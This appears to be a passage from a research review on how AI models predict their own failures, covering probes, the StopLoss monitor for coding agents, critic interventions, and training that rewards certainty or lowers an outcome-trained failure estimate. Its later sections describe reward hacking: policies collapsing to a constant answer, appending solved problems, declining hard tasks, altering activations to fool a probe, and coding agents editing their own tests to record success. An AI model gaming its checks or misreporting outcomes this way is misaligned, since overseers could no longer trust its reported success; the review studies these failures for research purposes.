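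| Model whose success is predicted | Question only, Qwen2.5-72B predicts | Question only, Llama3-70B predicts | With response, Qwen2.5-72B predicts | With response, Llama3-70B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen2.5-72B was the better predictor in all four comparisons, including those about Llama3-70B. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B knowing more of the answers. This general skill can hide a small advantage for self-prediction, but averaging over both targets cancels the skill difference. After averaging, self-prediction is 0.012 ahead when the predictor is given only the question and 0.017 behind when it is also given the response. Both differences are too small to support strong conclusions.

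In a further test, Qwen3-8B without training was the best judge of all five models, but it did worst when judging itself, with an AUROC of 0.794. This fits a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models judged their own answers less well than those of smaller models.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) raises the strongest objection, arguing that these tests can't detect privileged knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. In its data, pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. An outside model's internal sign of its own success therefore also predicts the target's success well.

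To get around this, the researchers trained linear probes to predict from a question whether a target model would answer it correctly. Each probe read either the target's own activations or another model's. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no reliable advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the target's own activations did better on factual questions for all three main models, but gave no advantage on maths. The factual advantage was absent in early layers and grew in deeper ones, as would be expected if it came from the model retrieving a memory.

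The effect is small. On TriviaQA, the average gap in AUROC across layers was between 0.015 and 0.034. The published gaps also imply that the probes on the target's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on disputed questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so even the privileged signal was close to chance there. The design probably exaggerates the effect. If an outside model's activations contain signs of its own success, those signs will predict the wrong outcome for the target on every disputed question, which may account for part of the gap.

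Methods that read much more of a model's internals can predict correctness very well. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) trained Gnosis, a network with about 5 million parameters, on outcome labels. Its input is a whole response's final-layer activations and attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.96 on competition maths and 0.89 on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.05 on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the same trivia answers without training for the task, had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.14.

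The comparison doesn't isolate the self-knowledge that the paper's title suggests. Gnosis had learned from recorded successes and failures on these kinds of task, and the outside judges in the main comparison had not. Gemini also had a higher AUROC than Gnosis in three of the twelve combinations of model and subject, including maths answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Ghasemabadi and Niu used a Gnosis head trained on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge the 4-billion-parameter version. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.93 on maths, from 0.89 to 0.86 on trivia and from 0.82 to 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A signal specific to one model's internal state should have transferred much less well.

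Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour offers more support for privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same behaviour. The paper also reports a rival explanation, that any model is better at predicting models similar to it and is most similar to itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers helped outside predictors anticipate its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger.

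Other tests found no evidence that models' self-predictions draw on knowledge specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how they would act in nine evaluations, for example whether they would give in to pushback. Other models' predictions about themselves fitted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent a prompt before the network processes it, matched models' own performance in the tests the paper examined. A review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed.

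Firm evidence that models can predict their own behaviour would not show that they can predict their own failures. A model can predict its answer exactly by simulating itself without being able to estimate whether that answer is right. The best-supported view is that models have a weak private signal about their factual recall, but that a predictor's capability and its access to past outcomes matter far more for predicting correctness.

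### StopLoss

Each outcome label for an agent requires a whole attempt, but one attempt provides many training examples. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) trains a small monitor on such examples to stop coding agents when they seem likely to fail.

The researchers collected attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at 4,867 software tasks and split the attempts into 61,315 windows. Each window contains the step number and the latest three actions with their results. The researchers labeled every window from a failed attempt "abort". They labeled windows from successful attempts "continue", except for the last two steps, which they labeled "deliver". They then fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-7B to produce these labels. The failure score is the copies' average probability for "abort".

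In use, the monitor checks an attempt at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it the first time the score reaches a threshold. Liang and colleagues took the highest score from each of a set of successful attempts and chose a threshold that would have stopped at most 5% of them.

The test tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. At the fifth step, the monitor's AUROC for attempts by GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.642 on Verified and 0.645 on Pro. The same Qwen2.5-7B models without outcome training scored 0.494 and 0.450, so they couldn't tell failures from successes. For attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't used in training, the trained monitor scored 0.604 and 0.645.

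Because failed attempts tend to be longer, Liang and colleagues also compared windows where agents had spent similar amounts of money. They also had larger, untrained models judge the same windows, and one of these judges was always the model doing the task.

| Tasks and agent | StopLoss, AUROC | Agent's own model as judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.633 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
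| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.561 | 0.602 | 0.747 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.614 | 0.639 | 0.657 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.579 | 0.598 | 0.695 (Claude Opus 5) |

Outcome training turned StopLoss from a useless monitor into a modestly useful one. But the agent's own model, which is much stronger and had no outcome training, ranked failures better in three of the four settings. That model saw only three steps of text, so the comparison doesn't test everything an agent could report about its own attempt.

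StopLoss's advantage is its low price. One check costs about $0.0002, while a check by the GPT judges costs 9 to 74 times as much. On Verified, the 425 GPT-5.6 Luna attempts used to test stopping cost $28.44 to run. Monitoring them cost $33.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.44 with StopLoss. The next table shows how stopping changed the cost of each task that still succeeded, including the cost of the monitor.

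| Tasks and agent | Successes stopped by mistake | Failures stopped | Cost per solved task, StopLoss | Cost per solved task, cheapest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% | +8.4% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% | +10.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% | 0.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% | −29.0% |

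Suppose stopping avoids a share g of the running cost, the monitor adds a share m, and it wrongly stops a share r of the successes. The cost per solved task then changes by the factor

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so the monitor pays for itself only if g is greater than m + r. Claude Opus 5 ranked failures best of all the judges and still lost money on Verified. It avoided 16.0% of the running cost but added 44.9%.

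The 24.2% saving on Pro looks much less attractive once the lost tasks are counted. StopLoss stopped 70 of GPT-5.6 Luna's attempts, 40 of which would have succeeded. Total spending fell by about 45%, but the agent solved 104 tasks instead of 144. This is worthwhile only if solved tasks are interchangeable and more tasks are always available. Someone who needs a particular bug fixed would have to rerun the attempt if StopLoss had stopped it.

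The threshold was meant to flag about 5% of successful attempts. It flagged 1.0% on Verified and 27.8% on Pro, although the monitor ranked attempts about equally well on both. Successful attempts on Pro tended to be longer, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Their scores may also have been higher. As with the GCM on TriviaQA, the ranking carried over to new tasks but the calibration didn't. StopLoss transferred to a new model less well than the GCM did, perhaps because it was trained only on GPT models.

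The errors are easy to understand. In one wrongly stopped attempt, the agent had struggled repeatedly with a faulty terminal and its score had reached 0.955, but it would have gone on to solve the task. In a failure that StopLoss missed, the agent's own tests had passed and it was ready to finish. The savings on Verified could easily have been smaller. In the larger set of 499 attempts, three of the eight failures that StopLoss correctly stopped accounted for 65.8% of the money saved.

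Monitors can also use an agent's confidence over the whole attempt. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a simple predictor to features of that confidence, such as its trend and stability. A general version of the predictor had the lowest expected calibration error of the methods compared on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that wasn't in its training data. Calibration error measures how closely estimates match observed rates, which StopLoss doesn't address because its score only has to cross a threshold.

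### When predicting failure doesn't prevent it

A failure estimate can be used to stop an attempt, which saves money but can't rescue the attempt. A more ambitious use is to warn the agent or make it try again. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an estimator that looked excellent and found that the interventions often made agents perform worse.

Their critic was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts, each labeled with the attempt's final outcome. On held-out tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. If it gave a step more than a 60% chance of leading to failure, the system either undid the latest action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per attempt.

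The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic, followed by the change in percentage points under the best of four versions. Each version paired one of the two responses with either calibrated or uncalibrated estimates.

| Agent | HotPotQA, multi-step questions | GAIA, assistant tasks | ALFWorld, simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%; −2.3 | 18.9%; −4.4 | 5.8%; +2.8 |
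| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%; 0.0 | 34.4%; −3.3 | 14.7%; +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%; −25.5 | 46.7%; −30.0 | 16.1%; +0.5 |

On HotPotQA, where agents usually succeeded, the best version either left the success rate unchanged or lowered it by up to 26 points. It helped only on ALFWorld, where agents nearly always failed. The 2.8-point gain there was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but it came from the best of several versions, and the researchers treat it as evidence only of the effect's direction.

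To see why a good predictor can do harm, let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic. Let r be the share of those failures that intervening turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes. The critic would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time, and it failed about 89% of the time. On HotPotQA, no agent failed on even half of the tasks.

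The formula is just a way of counting, so it will always agree with results from the same runs. Its value is in predicting a full trial from a pilot, and Vasudev and colleagues tested that only on ALFWorld. A pilot with an 11% success rate contains about five successes per run, which is very few for estimating how many successes an intervention will ruin. Some of the apparent rescues and losses must be due to chance, since agents don't solve the same tasks every time. For example, GLM-4.7's success rate on HotPotQA ranged from 66% to 74% over three runs with no critic.

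The AUROC of 0.94 comes from 1,372 steps, but the held-out data had only 21 tasks. Hathidara warns that steps from one attempt share a label, so treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. The figure also pools early and late steps, which alone can raise an AUROC, so it isn't comparable with StopLoss's 0.64 at a single early step. The critic was not well calibrated either. Its ECE was between 0.13 and 0.36 for the three agents, and still between 0.13 and 0.15 after temperature scaling.

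Better prediction would not have helped much. Counting only interventions on attempts that had failed without the critic gives an upper limit on the improvement in HotPotQA success of 4.0 to 7.7 points. Picking the better of two finished attempts, with perfect knowledge of which was right, raised success by 6.7 to 11.0 points without interrupting either attempt. Both gains depend on perfect foresight, so a real estimator would achieve less with either method.

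Most of the damage came from interrupting agents that were doing fine. On HotPotQA, every loss followed an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After the interruption, the agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. For Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% without interventions, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with equally frequent random ones. Waiting until after the fifth step to intervene gave 53%.

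## Training a model to lower its own failure estimate

Researchers can use a model's failure estimate to stop or interrupt attempts, but they can also train the model to lower the estimate. Rewarding the model for being certain of its answers lowers the estimate without requiring an answer key. The actual failure rate often falls at first too, but it usually rises again with long training on many problems.

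### Rewards for certainty

A certainty reward can come from the model's token probabilities. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward low entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token. For a response of T tokens, the reward in their method, RENT, is

reward = (1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

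where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The highest possible reward is zero. A position where two tokens each have a probability of 50% contributes −0.69, a split of 90% and 10% contributes −0.33, and a position where one token has all the probability contributes 0.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a related reward called self-certainty in their Intuitor method. Self-certainty measures how far each token distribution is from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

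Majority vote uses agreement between samples instead. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, have a model answer each problem N times (32 in their experiments). The reward for each answer y is

reward(y) = 1 if y matches the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

The average reward on a problem is the share of answers that match the majority. One minus that share is the disagreement among samples, one of the untrained failure estimates described earlier. Entropy and self-certainty aren't probabilities, but training on them also makes a model settle on one answer, which lowers disagreement.

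### How sharpening works

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a strength b multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. For a fixed reward, the best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact formula, which He and colleagues apply to majority vote:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / b) / Z

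Z is whatever total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and b is 0.5. The majority answer has a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies its probability by exp(2), or 7.39, which gives 4.43. The minority answer has a reward of 0 and stays at 0.40. Dividing both by their total of 4.83 gives new probabilities of 92% and 8%.

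| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (the failure estimate) | 40% | 8% |
| Actual failure rate if the majority answer is right | 40% | 8% |
| Actual failure rate if the minority answer is right | 60% | 92% |

The estimate falls by the same amount in both cases because the true answer never enters the calculation.

A real set of problems contains both cases. If the majority is right on 70% of the problems, the average failure rate falls from 46% to 33%, while the estimate falls from 40% to 8%. The model has improved by 13 points, but its estimate has gone from 6 points too low to 25 points too low. Training can therefore make a model more accurate while lowering its failure estimate by more than the improvement justifies.

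If the penalty stays tied to the original model, the probability of the majority answer stops rising at 92%. He et al. instead measure the penalty from the latest version of the model in each round, so a second round would raise the probability to 99%. They prove that it approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes that answer more likely. A weak penalty has much the same effect. At the strength of 0.001 that Shafayat et al. used, the formula puts virtually all the probability on the majority answer.

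He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding it for high average log-probability. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred.

### Early gains

Intuitor and RENT show that training a model to be more certain can raise its accuracy considerably. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition maths problems with three different rewards.

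| Test | Before training | True answers | Most common answer | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH500, competition maths | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, writing programs | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O, reasoning about code | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

On maths, models trained with self-certainty came within about three points of models trained on true answers. On code, which was not in the training data, they did better. Zhao and colleagues link this to longer reasoning, since the self-certainty models often reasoned in ordinary language before writing code.

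Self-certainty also still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones in these runs. On MATH500, right answers tended to have higher self-certainty, and the separation was clearer after Intuitor training than after training on true answers.

Some of the gains come from learning to answer in a usable form. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training the model had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing RENT with a reward that only checked the answer's format. RENT did better in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, accuracy was 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with RENT.

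RENT mostly trained on the same questions it was later tested on, without their answers. This setup suits someone who has a fixed set of questions to answer, but the results are weaker evidence of how well the method works on new questions. On GSM8K, the only test with separate training questions, RENT beat the format reward by 9.9 points for Mistral-7B, but the two were within one point of each other for the other five models. Most of those five already had high scores, which left less room for improvement.

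Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its average accuracy over five tests was 50.2% before training.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct format only | 52.8% |
| Random, 0 or 1 with equal chance | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| Low entropy | 57.7% |

Random rewards produced a gain about a third as large as low entropy did, and almost half as large as majority vote did. Low entropy's lead over majority vote comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other four tests, both average about 65.5%.

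### The rise and fall

The gains can disappear with longer training. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, and tested it on three other sets. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as in a run trained on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the starting accuracy and 75% of what the true-answer run eventually reached. With 16 problems per step, the decline began before the model had seen every problem once.

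Accuracy then fell as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and a final answer of 1. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 samples match, and it gives every problem a failure estimate of zero.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with five certainty rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, although the models failed in different ways. The decline was slowest with majority vote and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because longer ones have lower probabilities. Rewards that averaged entropy or log-probability over tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and improves the average.

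These results conflict with RENT's success in rewarding low entropy. Zhao and colleagues also report that entropy rewards caused a collapse in their tests. One likely reason for the conflict is that most RENT tests used small sets of training questions, while the runs that collapsed used thousands. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make RENT, their method, fail catastrophically.

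In experiments by He and colleagues, the timing of the collapse depended on both the starting model and the training settings, so the results only partly support their claim that it depends on the model rather than on engineering choices. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what the true answers would have given. It collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% throughout training for a version of the Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Smaller batches and more samples per problem made the collapse happen earlier, though the order in which seven models collapsed stayed about the same. The most stable settings they found delayed it to about 1,000 steps.

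Models that trained longer on majority-vote rewards before their reward accuracy fell below 1% also tended to gain more from training on true answers. He et al. therefore propose using a short majority-vote run to choose a model for further training, which used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs on all seven models. The test requires true answers to calculate reward accuracy, although they describe it as needing no labels.

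### Why wrong votes can still help

TTRL, an earlier majority-vote method, exceeded the accuracy of the original majority vote on MATH-500, which would be impossible if training only sharpened each answer separately. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of problems. Each training step adds up the changes from every problem in the batch and applies the total to one shared set of weights.

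A problem's own label has very little effect on what the model learns about that problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems for which the calculation was possible, but to a first approximation, the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

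Wrong votes do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions. The useful parts of the updates share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the batch size B. Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √B. Quadrupling a large batch therefore halves these errors relative to the useful signal. Errors that share a direction also grow in proportion to B, so a larger batch does not reduce them relative to the signal.

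Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with different rewards. They calculated the cosine between each reward's expected update and the expected update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine |
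|---|---|---|
| True answers, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, 20% flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True answers, 30% flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | Not applicable | 0.97 |

The value of 1.01 reflects sampling error. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random did not measurably worsen the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones made it much worse. For majority vote, the cosine was within sampling error of 1 on all five models tested. Self-certainty did slightly worse because it favours the same kinds of response on every problem.

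These measurements describe individual updates, mostly at the start of training. Wilson and colleagues also followed Qwen3-4B-Base through 20 training steps of 256 problems each. On MATH-500, training on majority-vote answers raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, and training on true answers raised it by 26.2. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Majority-vote training helped mostly by making single answers more often match what a vote would already have produced.

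Some of the improvement went beyond sharpening. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the original majority vote was wrong, the majority answer was correct on 13 after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement on them must have come from training on others.

The errors from different steps were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, but they built up slightly faster than random errors would. The runs were too short to show whether this buildup leads to the collapse seen in longer runs. Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail sooner when a model has widespread misconceptions or sees the same problems repeatedly, but they tested neither case.

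### Why training on many problems can cause collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using different random seeds and found the same pattern.

A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the model's original majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answers to those problems were all wrong, and agreement was approaching 100%. The model had lowered its failure estimate on the training problems without solving them, but its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. A low failure estimate on the training set is little evidence of either high or low accuracy on other problems.

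He and colleagues suggest that a small set causes only local changes to the model. Shafayat and colleagues suggest another reason, that the model soon runs out of things to learn. Once all its answers to a problem match, they receive the same reward. These training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem, so equal rewards leave nothing to reinforce.

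Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a mathematical model of a race. Each of N problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects every problem in the same way, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain format or number. Majority vote among three samples moves the log-odds, on average, in proportion to

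F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of the first answer. The push is positive when p is above 50% and negative when it is below.

Each problem receives only 1/N of the training signal for its own uᵢ, but v receives the signal from all of them. If half the problems favour each answer, the pushes on v cancel at first. Random sampling then tips v slightly one way. While most problems have a p between 21% and 79%, this small shift grows. Once the problems are more certain than that, it shrinks. With more problems, each one takes longer to become certain, which gives the shared shift more time to grow. Training collapses above a critical number of problems, roughly

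N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial random shift and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. For λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, G is 0.51. Ding's simulations suggest a value of about 2.6 for the numerator, so the formula predicts collapse above about 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. Models that started with confidence above 79% on every problem never collapsed in the simulations.

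This could explain why Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse by training on the easiest third of DAPO. That set had about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 that caused collapse for He and colleagues. But Shafayat and colleagues chose problems on which the model's initial answers agreed most or were most accurate, so the model was already fairly certain of its answers. Training stayed stable for three passes through the data, although they say longer training could still cause collapse.

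Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, which compared the sums of two groups of three digits. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back restored the collapse. However, predictions from the untrained network's measurements were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. The predictions ranked runs well by risk but underestimated how often runs collapsed, partly because the network's internal connections changed during training.

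A reward for using both answers equally often kept the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. The answers were balanced and confident but unrelated to the task. Checking whether a model gives varied answers is therefore not enough to detect a collapse. Ding did not test the theory on a language model.

The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different stages of training. Early on, errors from different problems have little in common and mostly cancel, as Wilson and colleagues measured. Over many steps, even a small shared error could grow as Ding describes. Confirming this would require measuring the errors in one language model from the start of training until it collapses.

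### Making the gains last

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and used them to choose when to stop. Accuracy on all their test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the chosen step was close to the best one for each.

They also tried taking all the majority votes from the starting model and keeping them fixed during training. This was more stable than updating the votes and reached similar accuracy. Because each problem had its own fixed target, the model could no longer earn a high reward by giving the same answer to every problem. But Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes gave much less of the true-answer update than fresh votes did, so they may slow learning.

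Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the responses, the model being trained learned within about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the reward, but accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this. The results probably differ because a fixed vote accepts only one answer per problem, while a fixed scorer can give a high reward to any text it predicts confidently.

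Zhao and colleagues found that the training algorithm also matters. Optimising self-certainty directly led to gaming and collapse, while policy-gradient training worked reliably in their experiments. Direct optimisation adjusts the weights to make token distributions more certain, whatever the text. Policy-gradient training treats the score as a fixed number and makes a response more likely only if it scores above the average for that problem. A rise in certainty across all responses therefore brings no extra reward. This reduces the pressure to game the estimate but doesn't remove it, since self-certainty still declined in the longer comparison by He and colleagues.

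He and colleagues see more promise in rewards based on checking when checking an answer is easier than finding it. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After the model produced an expression, they prompted it to check the expression and used its yes-or-no verdict as the reward. Accuracy on new puzzles was higher than with a reward based on log-probability. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own checks, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

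An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Training worked with both checking prompts tested for this version, but with only one for the base model. He and colleagues classify this reward as external, but the verdict still comes from the model being trained. A similar reward eventually led to gaming in the run by Rentschler and Roberts described earlier. Countdown is an unusually favourable case because the check is simple arithmetic, which a short program could do without error.

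## Training a model against an outcome-trained estimator

Self-certainty rewards can collapse in long runs, and they include no outside evidence that would prevent this. One remedy is to reward the policy for lowering an outcome-trained estimate of failure instead. The policy can still game this estimate, because its reward depends on the estimator's output, not on the real outcomes used to train the estimator.

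### Labels and estimators

An outcome label comes from checking one attempt. If a program checks whether an equation reaches its target, and the policy can't alter the program or its records, only a correct equation gets a success label. A fitted estimator gives the failure rate among past attempts with similar features, without checking the equation itself. The policy's reward therefore contains no new outcomes unless someone grades new attempts during training.

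Suppose an estimator can detect only whether an answer uses numbered steps. In the original policy's records, half of the answers use them, and 20% of those fail, compared with 60% of the rest. The researchers then train the policy to lower the estimate, and it learns to use numbered steps in every answer, which does not change whether the answers are correct.

| | Before training | After training |
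|---|---|---|
| Answers with numbered steps | 50% | 100% |
| Mean failure estimate | 40% | 20% |
| Actual failure rate | 40% | 40% |

Every label in this example is correct, and the estimator was perfectly calibrated on the original policy. Numbered steps correlated with success in that policy's answers, but training broke the correlation. Testing the estimator on held-out attempts would not have revealed the problem, because those attempts would also have come from the original policy.

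The same thing happens with reward models, which predict human preferences and usually provide the reward for training chat assistants. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), reward models fitted to fixed data become vulnerable once the policy drifts away from that data. Researchers call the result over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes measuring it as the gap between the score used in training and the score from a separate reference model. For failure estimates, over-optimisation can be measured by the comparison with actual failure rates described earlier.

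### How the estimate can fall without improvement

A policy can move towards outputs on which the estimator makes mistakes, as in the example, even if those mistakes are rare at first. If one wrong answer in ten thousand gets a failure estimate near zero, the AUROC hardly changes, but training makes that kind of answer more likely every time the policy samples it.

When the estimator is a probe on the policy's own activations, training can also lower the estimate for a wrong answer by changing the activations without changing the answer. Researchers can prevent this by passing the text through a frozen copy of the original model, where the same text always produces the same activations. The policy can then lower the estimate only by changing what it writes.

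A policy that can choose its tasks, decline them or give vaguer answers may avoid whatever is hard. The average estimate would then fall even if every estimate were accurate. Researchers can detect this by keeping the set of tasks fixed and counting a refusal as a failure.

Finally, the policy may influence the outcome record. A coding agent that can edit its own tests can turn a failure into a recorded success. For this reason, *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives editing test files as an example of an action to penalise. Comparing estimates with labels won't expose this, because the labels are also wrong. Someone has to prevent the agent from editing the tests or check a sample of the attempts independently.

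### A correctness probe as a reward

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (June 2026), Yeung and Ramaswamy tested an accurate probe both as a way to choose answers and as a reward. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the Countdown number puzzle. The study is small, with one task, one training algorithm and one probe-reward run from each of two starting points.

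They first trained the model for 100 steps on scores from an exact verifier, a program that gave 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it found no readable answer. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning. On problems not used in the fitting, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

The probe worked well as long as it didn't affect training. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the system answered only the highest-scoring half of the attempts, 98% of its answers were correct.

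Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's estimate of success as the only reward for another 100 steps. One run started from the outcome-trained model, and the other from an earlier version that had learned only from worked examples.

| | From the outcome-trained model | From the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure estimate | 55% → 1% | 53% → 1% |
| Verifier score during training | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
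| Accuracy of first answers on held-out problems | 55.0% → 23.6% | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The project's summary gives the losses as 25 and 22 points, but these come from different measures. The outcome-trained model's verifier score fell by 25 points, while the earlier model's held-out accuracy fell by 22. The outcome-trained model's held-out accuracy fell by 31 points.

In the run that started from the outcome-trained model, little seemed wrong for about 30 steps. The verifier score was 0.58 at step 20, slightly above its starting value. By step 60, the mean failure estimate had fallen to 5%, but the verifier score had dropped to 0.39. In the other run, the two measures had already diverged by step 20. The probe was trained on the outcome-trained model's answers, so it suited that model better, but this only delayed the failure.

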